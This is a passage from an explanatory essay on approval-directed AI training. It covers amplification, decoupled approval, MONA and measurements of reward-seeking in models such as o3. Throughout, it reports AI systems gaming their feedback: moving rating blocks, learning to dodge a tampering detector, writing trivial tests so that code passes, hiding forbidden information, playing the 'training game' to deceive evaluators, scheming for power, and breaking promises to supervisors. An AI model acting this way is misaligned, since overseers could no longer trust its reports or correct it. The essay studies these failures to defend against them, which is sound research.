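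Yudkowsky doubted that even a rough model of human approval would be safe. A system that predicts people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but define "utility" slightly differently from what they value. It might then predict that people would approve of a plan that kills them. Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction of what a person would say, so the question is how hard it would be for the system to notice the mistake. Ryan Carey added that Christiano's optimism seemed right for actions like those people normally take, but that a system searching far beyond them could still find a catastrophic action with a high predicted rating.

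Carey's distinction seems logically right to me, but it also shows that designers could address the problem by having Arthur choose among a few ordinary options. This would exclude some good ideas along with the bad ones.

### Goals inside the predictor

Arthur might also develop goals while predicting how Hugh would rate an action. It may have to decide which calculations to run, and the obvious way is to choose those that would help it predict well. Choosing calculations for that purpose is goal-directed behaviour, which the system was supposed to avoid.

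Christiano's answer is to make the internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. This could also help with errors in Hugh's ratings, since he would presumably disapprove of a search for actions that fool him. One reader objected that Hugh can misjudge a calculation as easily as an action, so the errors would only move to the internal decisions. The approach also can't cover every operation. Deciding whether Hugh would approve of moving a number from one part of memory to another itself requires moving numbers around, so the program has to carry out some operations without first checking for approval.

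In the follow-up, Christiano argues that some goal-directed reasoning inside Arthur may be harmless, because it would last only as long as it takes to choose one action, and a bad action would still get a bad rating. He assumes that the rating would catch any bad action the reasoning produces, which is least certain when the reasoning has found a way to fool Hugh. In 2014, Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build a capable approval-directed agent without internal goals.

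### The weaker of two judges

Under this design, Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. Suppose Arthur sees a chess move that gives up its queen and wins 12 moves later. If Hugh would still see only a lost queen after studying the position for hours, Arthur will play a more ordinary move.

Training on outcomes avoids this limit because the trainer can wait to see what an action leads to. If an assistant sends an important email, a trainer who rewards outcomes can wait to reward it until a good reply arrives. A trainer who rates the action has to judge the email before anyone has answered. This trainer could wait for the reply before rating the email, but a system that learns from such ratings can again gain from a series of steps that misleads the trainer by the end.

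Christiano lists several ways to raise the limit without using outcomes. Arthur can imagine how Hugh would rate an action if he had powerful computers or many assistants. Hugh can also rate small steps, such as which lines of play a chess program explores, instead of the final move. If he can think carefully about each of billions of small decisions, the whole system may be much smarter than he is. One approval-directed system can also help Hugh oversee the next.

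### Strengthening the overseer

Christiano developed the last of these ideas into a programme called iterated amplification. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for a person who answers questions with help from a model M. The simplest version works like this:

1. A person answers questions, passing parts of each question to copies of the current model.
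2. The developers train the model to imitate the answers of the person and model together.
3. The person uses the improved model to answer harder questions, and the process repeats.

Suppose the person always splits a question into three parts, and the first model is as good as one person working alone. If nothing gets lost in training, the second model then does the work of four people, the third 13 and the fifth 121. In the limit, the model imitates an enormous tree of people consulting one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The method works only for problems that people can break into easier parts. If some problems need a flash of insight, a tree of people may never solve them.

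Approval-based amplification changes the second step by training the model to give answers that the person, helped by the model, rates highly. People can often recognise a good idea they would never have had, so Hubinger thinks a model trained for approval might become more capable than one trained to imitate people. He thinks it might also learn faster.

But the resulting tree contains models as well as people. Between each person and the next is a model trained to win approval, which has an incentive to fool the person who rates it. It might hide facts or make its internal workings harder to inspect. Hubinger therefore thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that the whole tree is safe. He also warns that if it takes a long time to discover which ideas are bad, the method will look better than it is.

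One partial remedy is for the person to decide what they would have done before seeing the model's answer, then rate the answer by how close it comes to that. This brings back the tree of people, but the model no longer gets credit for ideas the person would not have had.

The same difficulty affects the proposed safety check, in which the person and model also estimate the chance that the trained model will do something catastrophic. The check could improve oversight if approval training produces more helpful assistants, or weaken it if those assistants have learned to get past the overseer. Hubinger compares the designs in theory, so his assessment identifies incentives but doesn't show how strongly real models would respond to them.

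Yudkowsky objected to amplification more broadly in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that he could not see any concrete set-up in which all the parts of the scheme worked together. One of his worries was that a system made of well-meaning parts may not be well-meaning itself. If each worker carries out one small step of an optimisation algorithm that none of them understands, none can tell whether the algorithm is being used for good or evil.

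Supporters answer that with amplification, people never have to control a system far more capable than they are, because each new model is only slightly more capable than the trusted one that helps oversee it. But if producing the first trustworthy model requires a very powerful learning algorithm, the dangerous step may come before there is any trusted model to help.

Byrnes, who analysed the reward button, rejects iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) because he doesn't think it would produce very powerful AI. He nevertheless tries to save approval-direction in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026), where he focuses on which version of the overseer judges a plan. The current overseer will reject a plan to brainwash them, even though their brainwashed self would approve it.

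He points out two problems that remain without amplification. A person considers several plans every second, so a useful AI might need billions or trillions of judgments. No real person could supply that many, and a learned model of the person may go wrong where it differs from them. The overseer's ignorance also matters more once their judgment is part of how the AI thinks. If the AI is inventing new nanotechnology, the overseer may not understand the words in its plan, let alone know whether the plan is worth trying.

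### Whose decision theory?

Christiano also claims that approval-direction makes few early design decisions permanent. If designers give an AI the wrong goal, or a bad way of handling tiny probabilities, the AI may never correct it. Arthur will change how it reasons, and even who oversees it, if Hugh would approve. This makes early design mistakes easier to fix, but Arthur will also act on Hugh's mistakes, such as handing oversight to someone who has tricked him.

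Christiano hoped designers could leave open, among other things, decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) works out when designers can do this.

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take only the closed box or take both. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what is in the closed box. It values taking one box at 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000, and taking both at $101,000. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice can cause. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking one.

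Two decision theories are involved when an approval-directed agent faces this choice. The agent uses one to seek a high rating, and the overseer uses the other to estimate how good the agent's choice was. Oesterheld shows that the outcome depends on what the overseer sees before rating.

| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | If the overseer sees the money | If the overseer sees only the choice |
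|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Takes both | Takes both |
| Causal | Evidential | Takes both | Takes one |
| Evidential | Causal | Takes one | Takes both |
| Evidential | Evidential | Takes one | Takes one |

In Newcomb's problem, if the overseer sees how much money the agent gets, the rating reflects that amount. The agent then has to predict the amount, and uses its own decision theory to do so. If the overseer sees only the agent's choice, the overseer's decision theory determines the rating. An evidential overseer will rate taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. Even a causal agent will then take one box, because its choice causes the rating. A causal overseer who thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty will rate taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000, so even an evidential agent will take both.

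The proof covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, and it assumes the overseer knows everything the agent knows. In many real cases, an overseer would learn from both the choice and its results, and designers would need to make the two theories agree. Oesterheld left open which theory, if any, describes current learning algorithms. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, takes up that question for algorithms that learn the value of each action.

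Christiano's claim therefore holds for decision theory if Hugh rates an action before he learns anything new about the world. Such ratings are less accurate, and Oesterheld notes that they may slow the agent's learning. Hugh also loses the benefit of hindsight, one of the advantages Christiano wanted to give him.

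## Keeping an action from influencing its own rating

Christiano suggested defining approval as the rating the human overseer would give if the action had not happened. Such ratings are hard to collect. If a user rates an assistant in the evening, for example, the assistant has already acted and may have changed the user's mood or the ratings file.

The assistant could describe an action, wait for the user's rating, and only then act. Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical because someone has to rate every step before the system can take it. Their alternative, decoupled approval, gives similar protection without the wait.

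### Acting on one choice and learning from another

With decoupled approval, the system makes two choices at every step but carries out only one of them:

1. In situation s, the system draws an action a from its policy. It also draws a query k, which is another possible action, independently from the same policy.
2. It carries out a.
3. The overseer rates k, as something the system could have done in s.
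4. The system uses this rating to make k more or less likely in future. It gets no rating for a.

The update rule is

θ_new = θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s)

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α sets the size of each adjustment, and d is the rating as it arrives. The last factor is the direction in which θ has to move to make k more likely. A high rating moves θ a long way in that direction, and a negative rating moves it the opposite way. If k were always the same as a, this would be the policy gradient, a standard method of reinforcement learning, so the change to existing software is small.

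Suppose the assistant raises the scores in the ratings file while the user is rating a proposal to draft a letter. The inflated rating makes the assistant more likely to draft letters, but it gives no credit to editing the file. On another day, the assistant drafts the letter while the user rates a proposal to edit the file. Drafting the letter doesn't change the ratings, so the proposal keeps the low rating the user gave it.

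The proof that this works is short. Let δ(s, k) be the overseer's true rating of k, and suppose that the action a adds some amount c to whatever rating arrives. The average update is then proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The final term is a product of two averages because c depends only on a, and the system drew a and k independently. The second of those averages is always zero:

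Σ π(k | s) × ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible queries always add up to 1, so changing θ doesn't change their sum. The term containing c therefore vanishes, and the average update is the same as if nobody had altered the ratings. In ordinary learning, k is the same as a, so c depends on the action the system is learning about, and the last term doesn't split in this way.

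### The button example

Suppose a system can either work, which the overseer rates +1, or press a button, which the overseer rates −1. Pressing the button also adds 10 to the rating the system receives.

An ordinary learner gets 1 when it works and −1 + 10 = 9 when it presses, so it learns to press.

Let p be the chance that a decoupled learner presses the button on a given step. When the overseer rates working, the learner receives an average rating of 1 + 10p. When the overseer rates pressing, the average is −1 + 10p. If p is 0.3, the averages are 4 and 2. Working averages 2 points more than pressing whatever p is, so the system learns to work and p falls towards zero.

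The bonus cancels only on average. If the system presses the button on a step when the overseer happens to be rating that action, it receives a 9 and becomes more likely to press the button again. It takes many steps to outweigh this, which makes learning noisier.

The cancellation can also fail with algorithms, such as Q-learning, that keep a running estimate of how good each action is. Suppose the system presses 90% of the time during half its training and 10% during the other half. Because queries come from the same policy as actions, most of the ratings of pressing arrive while the system is pressing often and the bonus is common.

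| | Average rating of working | Average rating of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| While p is 0.9 | 10 | 8 |
| While p is 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| All ratings counted equally | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Rarely asked queries given more weight | 6 | 4 |

Working is ahead of pressing in both periods, but pressing comes out far ahead when the learner pools the ratings. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making the update larger when the query was unlikely. They tested the correction on a nearly identical example, with 100 runs from random starting points. The learner favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs with the correction, 15% with decoupling but no correction, and none without decoupling.

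### When tampering raises some ratings more than others

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. The table shows what happens in the button example under other assumptions.

| What a press does | Average rating of working | Average rating of pressing | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to every rating | 1 + 10p | −1 + 10p | To work |
| Replaces every rating with 10 | 1 + 9p | −1 + 11p | To work, but very slowly if p is near 1 |
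| Adds 10 to ratings of pressing and 6 to ratings of working | 1 + 6p | −1 + 10p | To press, if p is above 0.5 |
| Adds 10 to ratings of pressing only | 1 | −1 + 10p | To press, if p is above 0.2 |

Uesato and colleagues call actions of the last kind "self-aggrandizing", because they raise their own ratings. They think their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect that decoupling can still work where such actions are rare. In the last row, for example, a system that starts out pressing less than a fifth of the time will learn to press even less.

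The same distinction applies to influence over people. If an assistant puts its user in a good mood, the user gives higher ratings to everything it might have done, and the effect cancels out. But decoupling doesn't protect against an assistant that persuades its user that errors don't matter, because that raises the ratings of careless reports in particular.

Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder, because the user has to judge an email the assistant never sent and imagine what would have followed.

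### Apples and movable blocks

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a set of simulated 3D rooms where feedback is stored in physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents the current rating, so an agent that pushes or throws a block changes the number it learns from. Moving one block corrupts the next rating, and moving the other corrupts all later ones.

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Standing on a sensor opens the door, and taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. The approval came from a network that had learned the task with a secure reward. It rated actions only by how well they helped collect apples, with no added penalty for tampering.

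An episode counted as tampering if the rating the agent saw ever differed from the true rating by more than 10 points. The return is the number of points the agent really earned.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
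| Approval without decoupling, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a secure signal | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure signal gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is presumably the rate of accidental bumps. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate but scored slightly fewer points.

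Approval training without decoupling accounted for most of the improvement over standard training. Approval agents are short-sighted because they learn from each rating alone. Walking across a room to reach the blocks brings no immediate reward, so they never learned to do it. They tampered only when they came across the blocks while collecting apples. They would then throw one and carry on with the task. Decoupling removed much of this tampering.

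How much decoupling adds therefore depends on whether the assistant would come across chances to tamper while doing good work. It also depends on how much a single action can include. If "tidy up my files" counts as one action, it could include altering the ratings file, and short-sightedness would not prevent that.

When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on an agent that had not trained against it, it caught every episode with tampering. An agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

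The other tests gave mixed results. Decoupled approval reached at least 80% of the ideal return on all 1,000 small, randomly generated tasks, while approval without decoupling did so on 35% of them. But in a second REALab task, where the approval network had learned to avoid tampering, all the approval agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, and decoupling made no clear difference. All of these experiments used a simulated overseer with accurate knowledge of the task, and the REALab agents needed about 100 million training steps, far more than any person could rate.

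### Hacks that take more than one step

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply the same short-sightedness to agents built on language models. They divide reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action gets a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy gets a high total reward, and at least two of its steps are each necessary for that reward but not sufficient alone.

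Suppose the assistant persuades its user on Monday to replace a careful evening review with a one-click form. From Tuesday on, it hands in polished but poor work that the form doesn't catch. The assistant needs both steps to gain anything, because the form doesn't raise the ratings of honest work and the old review would have caught the poor work. If honest work gets a 7 every day, while the plan gets a 6 on Monday from a slightly irritated user and a 9 on each of the next four days, the plan earns 42 points over the week instead of 35.

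Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be the more serious problem for advanced systems. A longer series of actions gives a system more ways to undermine the evaluation, and can take it into situations that people haven't seen before and so can't judge well.

Their method is called MONA, for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the system learns to choose the action a that maximises

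r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. Ordinary training would use the rewards that actually arrive later in place of the forecast.

On Monday, the assistant compares 7 plus the forecast for a day's honest work with 6 plus the forecast for introducing the form. Honest work scores higher unless the user sees some reason why the form will lead to better work, even if the user doesn't realise that the form is a trick. The 9s that would follow from Tuesday onwards don't affect what the assistant learns about Monday.

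Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about control incentives, using the kind of diagram that Everitt and colleagues drew for reward tampering. In ordinary training, the arrows run from an action to the next situation and on to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. With MONA, the agent maximises only the current step's immediate reward and forecast, so it has an incentive to control those two and the situation they depend on, but nothing later.

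So a MONA agent still has a reason to make its current action look better than it is. The REALab agents that learned from approval without decoupling were trained in nearly the same way, and their tampering rates of 18% and 26% suggest how much tampering can remain when it takes only a single step.

### Writing easy tests

In the main experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) had to solve programming problems without an outside check on its answers. It first wrote ten tests for a problem, and another copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness. The model then wrote a program and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passed. This reward counted ten times as much as the score for the tests. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation, with ten runs of each method. The model was already good at such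 problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that in ordinary training, the reward for the program also reinforced the tests that came before it.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was cheating heavily. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always gave the same answer. The MONA model called the standard sorting function, and its tests covered more unusual cases. It scored lower than the ordinary model on the training reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

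In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) pointed out to Lindner, one of MONA's developers, that ten copies of a trivial test are all valid and correct. If the rater judged tests only on validity and correctness, MONA would reward trivial tests as much as thorough ones, and the model might write trivial ones because they are easy.

Lindner replied that in that case nothing would push the model towards trivial tests either, so it would probably keep its original habits. He also thought that the rater had slightly favoured thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that a human overseer would do the same. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment is good evidence that MONA removes the pressure to set up a later cheat, but it does not show how much the rater's preference for thorough tests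 contributed to the good ones.

The model sometimes also found a single-step hack, writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA does nothing to prevent this, but a penalty for long programs did, because listing every answer takes a lot of code.

### Blocking the camera

Another experiment used a 4 by 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent got 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step, so it could earn almost twice as much by blocking the camera's view with a box and then pushing both boxes in. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, which limited the total step penalty to half a point.

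Farquhar and colleagues produced the overseer's forecasts by calculating how well an agent that did the job properly would do from each position. They varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate forecasts, an agent that looked one step ahead did the job properly, while agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. With noisy forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to finish the job at all, but it still performed well without cheating over a range of distances. The agent could safely look further ahead when blocking the camera took more boxes.

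They also trained neural networks on the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data they released. Ordinary training ended with cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the MONA agents had avoided blocking the camera only because they had never discovered that strategy. They started training from a network that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed this behaviour in about the time a new network takes to learn the task.

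In a third experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training taught a language model to secretly pass forbidden information from one step to the next, but training with MONA did not.

### Where the forecast comes from

MONA depends on the forecast being independent of the action's actual consequences. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce such a forecast, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

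| What the overseer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task | Gives no credit to good plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Judges how useful the action will be if the system carries on | The system can still make the action look good |
| Consults a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a trick |
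| Finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | The action may steer the overseer into completing the trick |
| Lets the system finish the task in a simulator | Most of the incentives of ordinary training come back |
| Waits for the real result | This is ordinary training |

They expect the second row to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. They also tried something close to the fourth row, by having a frozen model finish the task and using its result as the forecast. Multi-step hacking returned, because the system they were training learned to leave hints that influenced the frozen model.

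Even when an overseer only imagines an action's outcomes, those predictions can affect its rating. Filan raised Richard Ngo's 2020 objection to short-sighted training. An overseer might read the first paragraph of a book an AI is writing and imagine the rest. If the overseer predicts a bestseller but fails to see that it will be propaganda, the first paragraph gets a high rating for setting up the propaganda.

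Filan pointed out that the danger arises when an overseer foresees the bestseller but not the propaganda. An overseer who doesn't foresee the bestseller gives the paragraph no extra credit, and one who foresees the propaganda marks it down. Lindner agreed, but thought people were unlikely to predict a result accurately while missing how it came about. He considered this a more realistic risk with prediction markets.

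Filan's best counterexample was delegation. If a system sets up a company and tells it to maximise profits, the overseer can reasonably predict profits without knowing how the company will make them. Lindner accepted that approving such a step amounts to rewarding the outcome in advance, and said the team had no general solution. A ban on delegation would be hard to enforce, since asking anyone for help is a kind of delegation.

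There is also no proof that a short-sighted agent will avoid multi-step hacks. It may carry one out by chance if every step looks good at the time. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91, so the effect of a longer horizon isn't consistent. They think an agent is much less likely to find a hack by luck than by being trained to search for one, and that a hack found by luck is less dangerous.

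### What it costs

A MONA agent will almost always score lower than an ordinary one on the measure used in training, because it isn't maximising total reward. Whether it does worse work depends on how accurate that measure is. When the measure is accurate, as in a board game, ignoring real outcomes throws away useful information.

In 2016, AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, looked like a blunder at first but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would have found it difficult, if not impossible, to learn such a move, because no overseer would have forecast its value.

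Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it. Filan suggested training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgment as the forecast, to see how much better than the amateur it could become. Lindner liked the idea and compared it to supervising research, where he can often tell that a student's proposal is excellent even if he would not have thought of it.

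A theorem by Farquhar and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. Suppose the forecast for each action is the reward an expert would earn by taking over afterwards. At each step, the system chooses the action that would be best if the expert did the rest. They prove that this system will earn at least as much on average as the expert, whereas a perfect imitator would earn exactly as much. With perfect forecasts, it would find the best possible policy.

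Real forecasts will be much rougher, and Heath made a first attempt to test this by replacing the perfect forecasts in the camera task with simple learned ones. One model predicted the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another predicted the chance that it belonged to the cheating behaviour, and the difference between them was used as the approval score. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the job properly only 11.9% of the time.

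This is weak evidence about safety because an agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat. Heath's agents also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most versions only once. With more training, the agent might have become competent or begun to cheat, and he doesn't claim to know which.

### Choosing the size of a step

Ordinary RLHF is already close to MONA, as Lindner told Filan, because it usually trains a chatbot on the rating of one reply at a time. MONA matters more for agents that work alone for long periods. Developers might let such an agent work for an hour and ask whether its approach looks promising, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result.

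Longer steps let the agent discover better strategies, but MONA doesn't protect against anything that fits inside a single step. Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the system couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up something that people couldn't undo. For a very capable system, that step might be quite short, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure it.

Farquhar and colleagues considered the systems of 2025 too weak to need MONA, and instead advised developers to watch for reward hacking and fix it as it appeared. But they warned against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training, because the system may learn to evade the monitor, as the REALab agent did with its detector. They compared such training to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind. They thought developers might need MONA sooner if even a few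 disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some.

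## Does training on approval produce a system that wants approval?

Decoupled approval and MONA change which behaviour training rewards, but they don't settle whether a system trained that way will want approval. Researchers have argued about this from theory for years and have recently begun to measure it.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a system without becoming what the system wants. When you eat pizza with friends, the rewarding taste strengthens the thoughts that led you to eat it. Most of those thoughts are about your friends, the nearby restaurant and the slice on your plate, so you come to want more evenings like that one. You would most directly come to want reward itself if you were already choosing pizza because you expected it to be rewarding.

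Turner applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's ways of spotting, grabbing and binning rubbish. If the robot later learns that the button exists, it has no habit of trying to get it pressed. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to care about the button, and it would then bin less rubbish.

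Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. The rated assistant would qualify if it reliably preferred a rating of 10 for a report it never wrote to a rating of 0 for an excellent report it did write.

Turner answers the objection that training selects systems that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward for reaching the only red object in a room, training favours seeking red things as much as seeking reward. Evolution likewise favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people didn't end up with that as their overriding aim.

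Turner also makes two concessions that matter for today's chatbots. First, training on a wide range of tasks may strengthen thoughts about reward more than thoughts about a particular task, because thoughts about reward can help with many tasks, while thoughts about mazes help only with mazes. Second, Turner had not worked out what happens when the system starts as a language model, which has read about rewards and graders before it receives any reward.

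### Why a system might come to aim at reward

Christiano objected in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that a system that understands the world well will usually score higher by doing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so training will tend to favour the first approach. He also thought people were weak evidence, because much more goes on in a human brain than a search for behaviour that gets high reward.

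Byrnes took a middle position, saying that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximise reward. Early in training, reward and finished tasks occur together, so the agent might come to want either or both. His reward-button plan depends on designers being able to deliberately make an agent want reward.

The disagreement is about how often the reward fails to match the task. Turner thinks a system that already wants to finish tasks could avoid the experiences that would teach it to want reward, as a person can decide never to try a drug. Christiano answered that this works only if the reward matches the task perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that a system trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out what will please the person rating it. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal,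 but noted that training has other biases that could outweigh a slight advantage.

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) explains why human feedback would keep producing such gaps. The paper's fictional AI, Alex, which Mallen later borrowed, understands that it is a model in training and knows how its evaluators think. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun. Modern evaluators also have mistaken beliefs, and they notice some kinds of harm much more readily than others.

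Cotra expects Alex to learn to "play the training game", which means doing whatever looks best to the evaluators and knowingly ignoring their intentions when the two conflict. Penalties for bad behaviour and more thoughtful evaluators would change which answers score well, but honesty would at best score as well as playing the game, and only if training never included a case where Alex could see that dishonesty would score higher. Cotra deliberately assumes a company that takes only obvious precautions, so her argument is about what happens without special effort.

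Her argument is mainly about behaviour. Even if Alex wanted to help people, it would have to play the training game to keep its score up, just as it would if it wanted reward or something stranger.

### Approval as an end or a means

Reward-seeking can be terminal or instrumental. An instrumental reward-seeker might want approval in order to avoid retraining or gain influence later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith calls an AI a "schemer" if it scores well in training as part of a plan to get power for itself or other AIs. A schemer has to know what training rewards, care about what happens after the period its reward covers, and believe that scoring well now will lead to more power later.

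Suppose the rated assistant gets a 9 every evening. Here are four motives that could produce that score, each with a guess at what the assistant would do if the ratings ended.

| What the assistant wants | Why it works well while rated | What it might do without ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work | It values the work | Keep working well |
| High ratings for their own sake | Good work gets high ratings | Neglect the work, or try to get the ratings back |
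| Influence over its company | A well-rated assistant gets more responsibility | Use its influence, and work well only where that helps |
| Long documents | Long documents happened to get high ratings | Keep writing long documents |

The user sees the same 9 in every row. Marking down bad behaviour doesn't show which motive an assistant has either, because one that wants ratings or influence will stop doing whatever gets marked down.

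Carlsmith puts the chance of substantial scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than people at most things, understands its situation, and has had standard training, including RLHF, on long real-world tasks. He says he is "just pulling a number from my gut". One reason it isn't higher is that scheming takes effort. Another is that until a model understands its situation, training penalises long-term goals that reduce its reward. Shorter training tasks might lower the risk. A model that wants reward for its own sake can also be dangerous, since it may pretend to be aligned, or even try to take control, to get reward.

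### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model, such as a program that runs tests or a reward model.

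When the grader and the developer want the same thing, the model's behaviour can't show which of them it is following. The researchers therefore had to make the model believe, falsely, that the two wanted different things. Stating this in a prompt works badly, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. Instead, they continued training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated the false claim as established fact. The documents described what graders reward but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

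One version uses a harmless matter of programming style. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. The test works like this:

1. One copy of the model trains on documents in which graders reward comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. Another copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Both copies solve the same programming problems.
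4. The researchers measure how often each copy uses comprehensions.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, they define the grader gap as

grader gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions − rate when the grader wants loops

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second copy uses them 30% of the time, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap.

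Each set of documents has to include an opposing preference because a model that learns only that graders like comprehensions may infer that users like them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership agreed with the law, and started using them.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The grader-pleasing model had a gap of 81 points when the documents set graders against users. On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing lean towards graders. That is plausible,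 but it means a small gap in the grader's favour is weak evidence by itself.

### What happened during o3's training

The researchers then tested four checkpoints, copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of training meant to make it more capable. None had had safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The gaps changed little when the documents set these other authorities against one another, so the later checkpoints were not simply more obedient to whatever they had read. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

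Changing programming style to please a grader does no harm, so the researchers also tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could not finish its programming job without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants finishing | Difference |
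|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but believing that only the leadership wanted honesty made almost no difference. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

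Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with a flawed reward. Both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. In the comprehension test, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version Redwood had trained. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have made these models more responsive to the grader in general.

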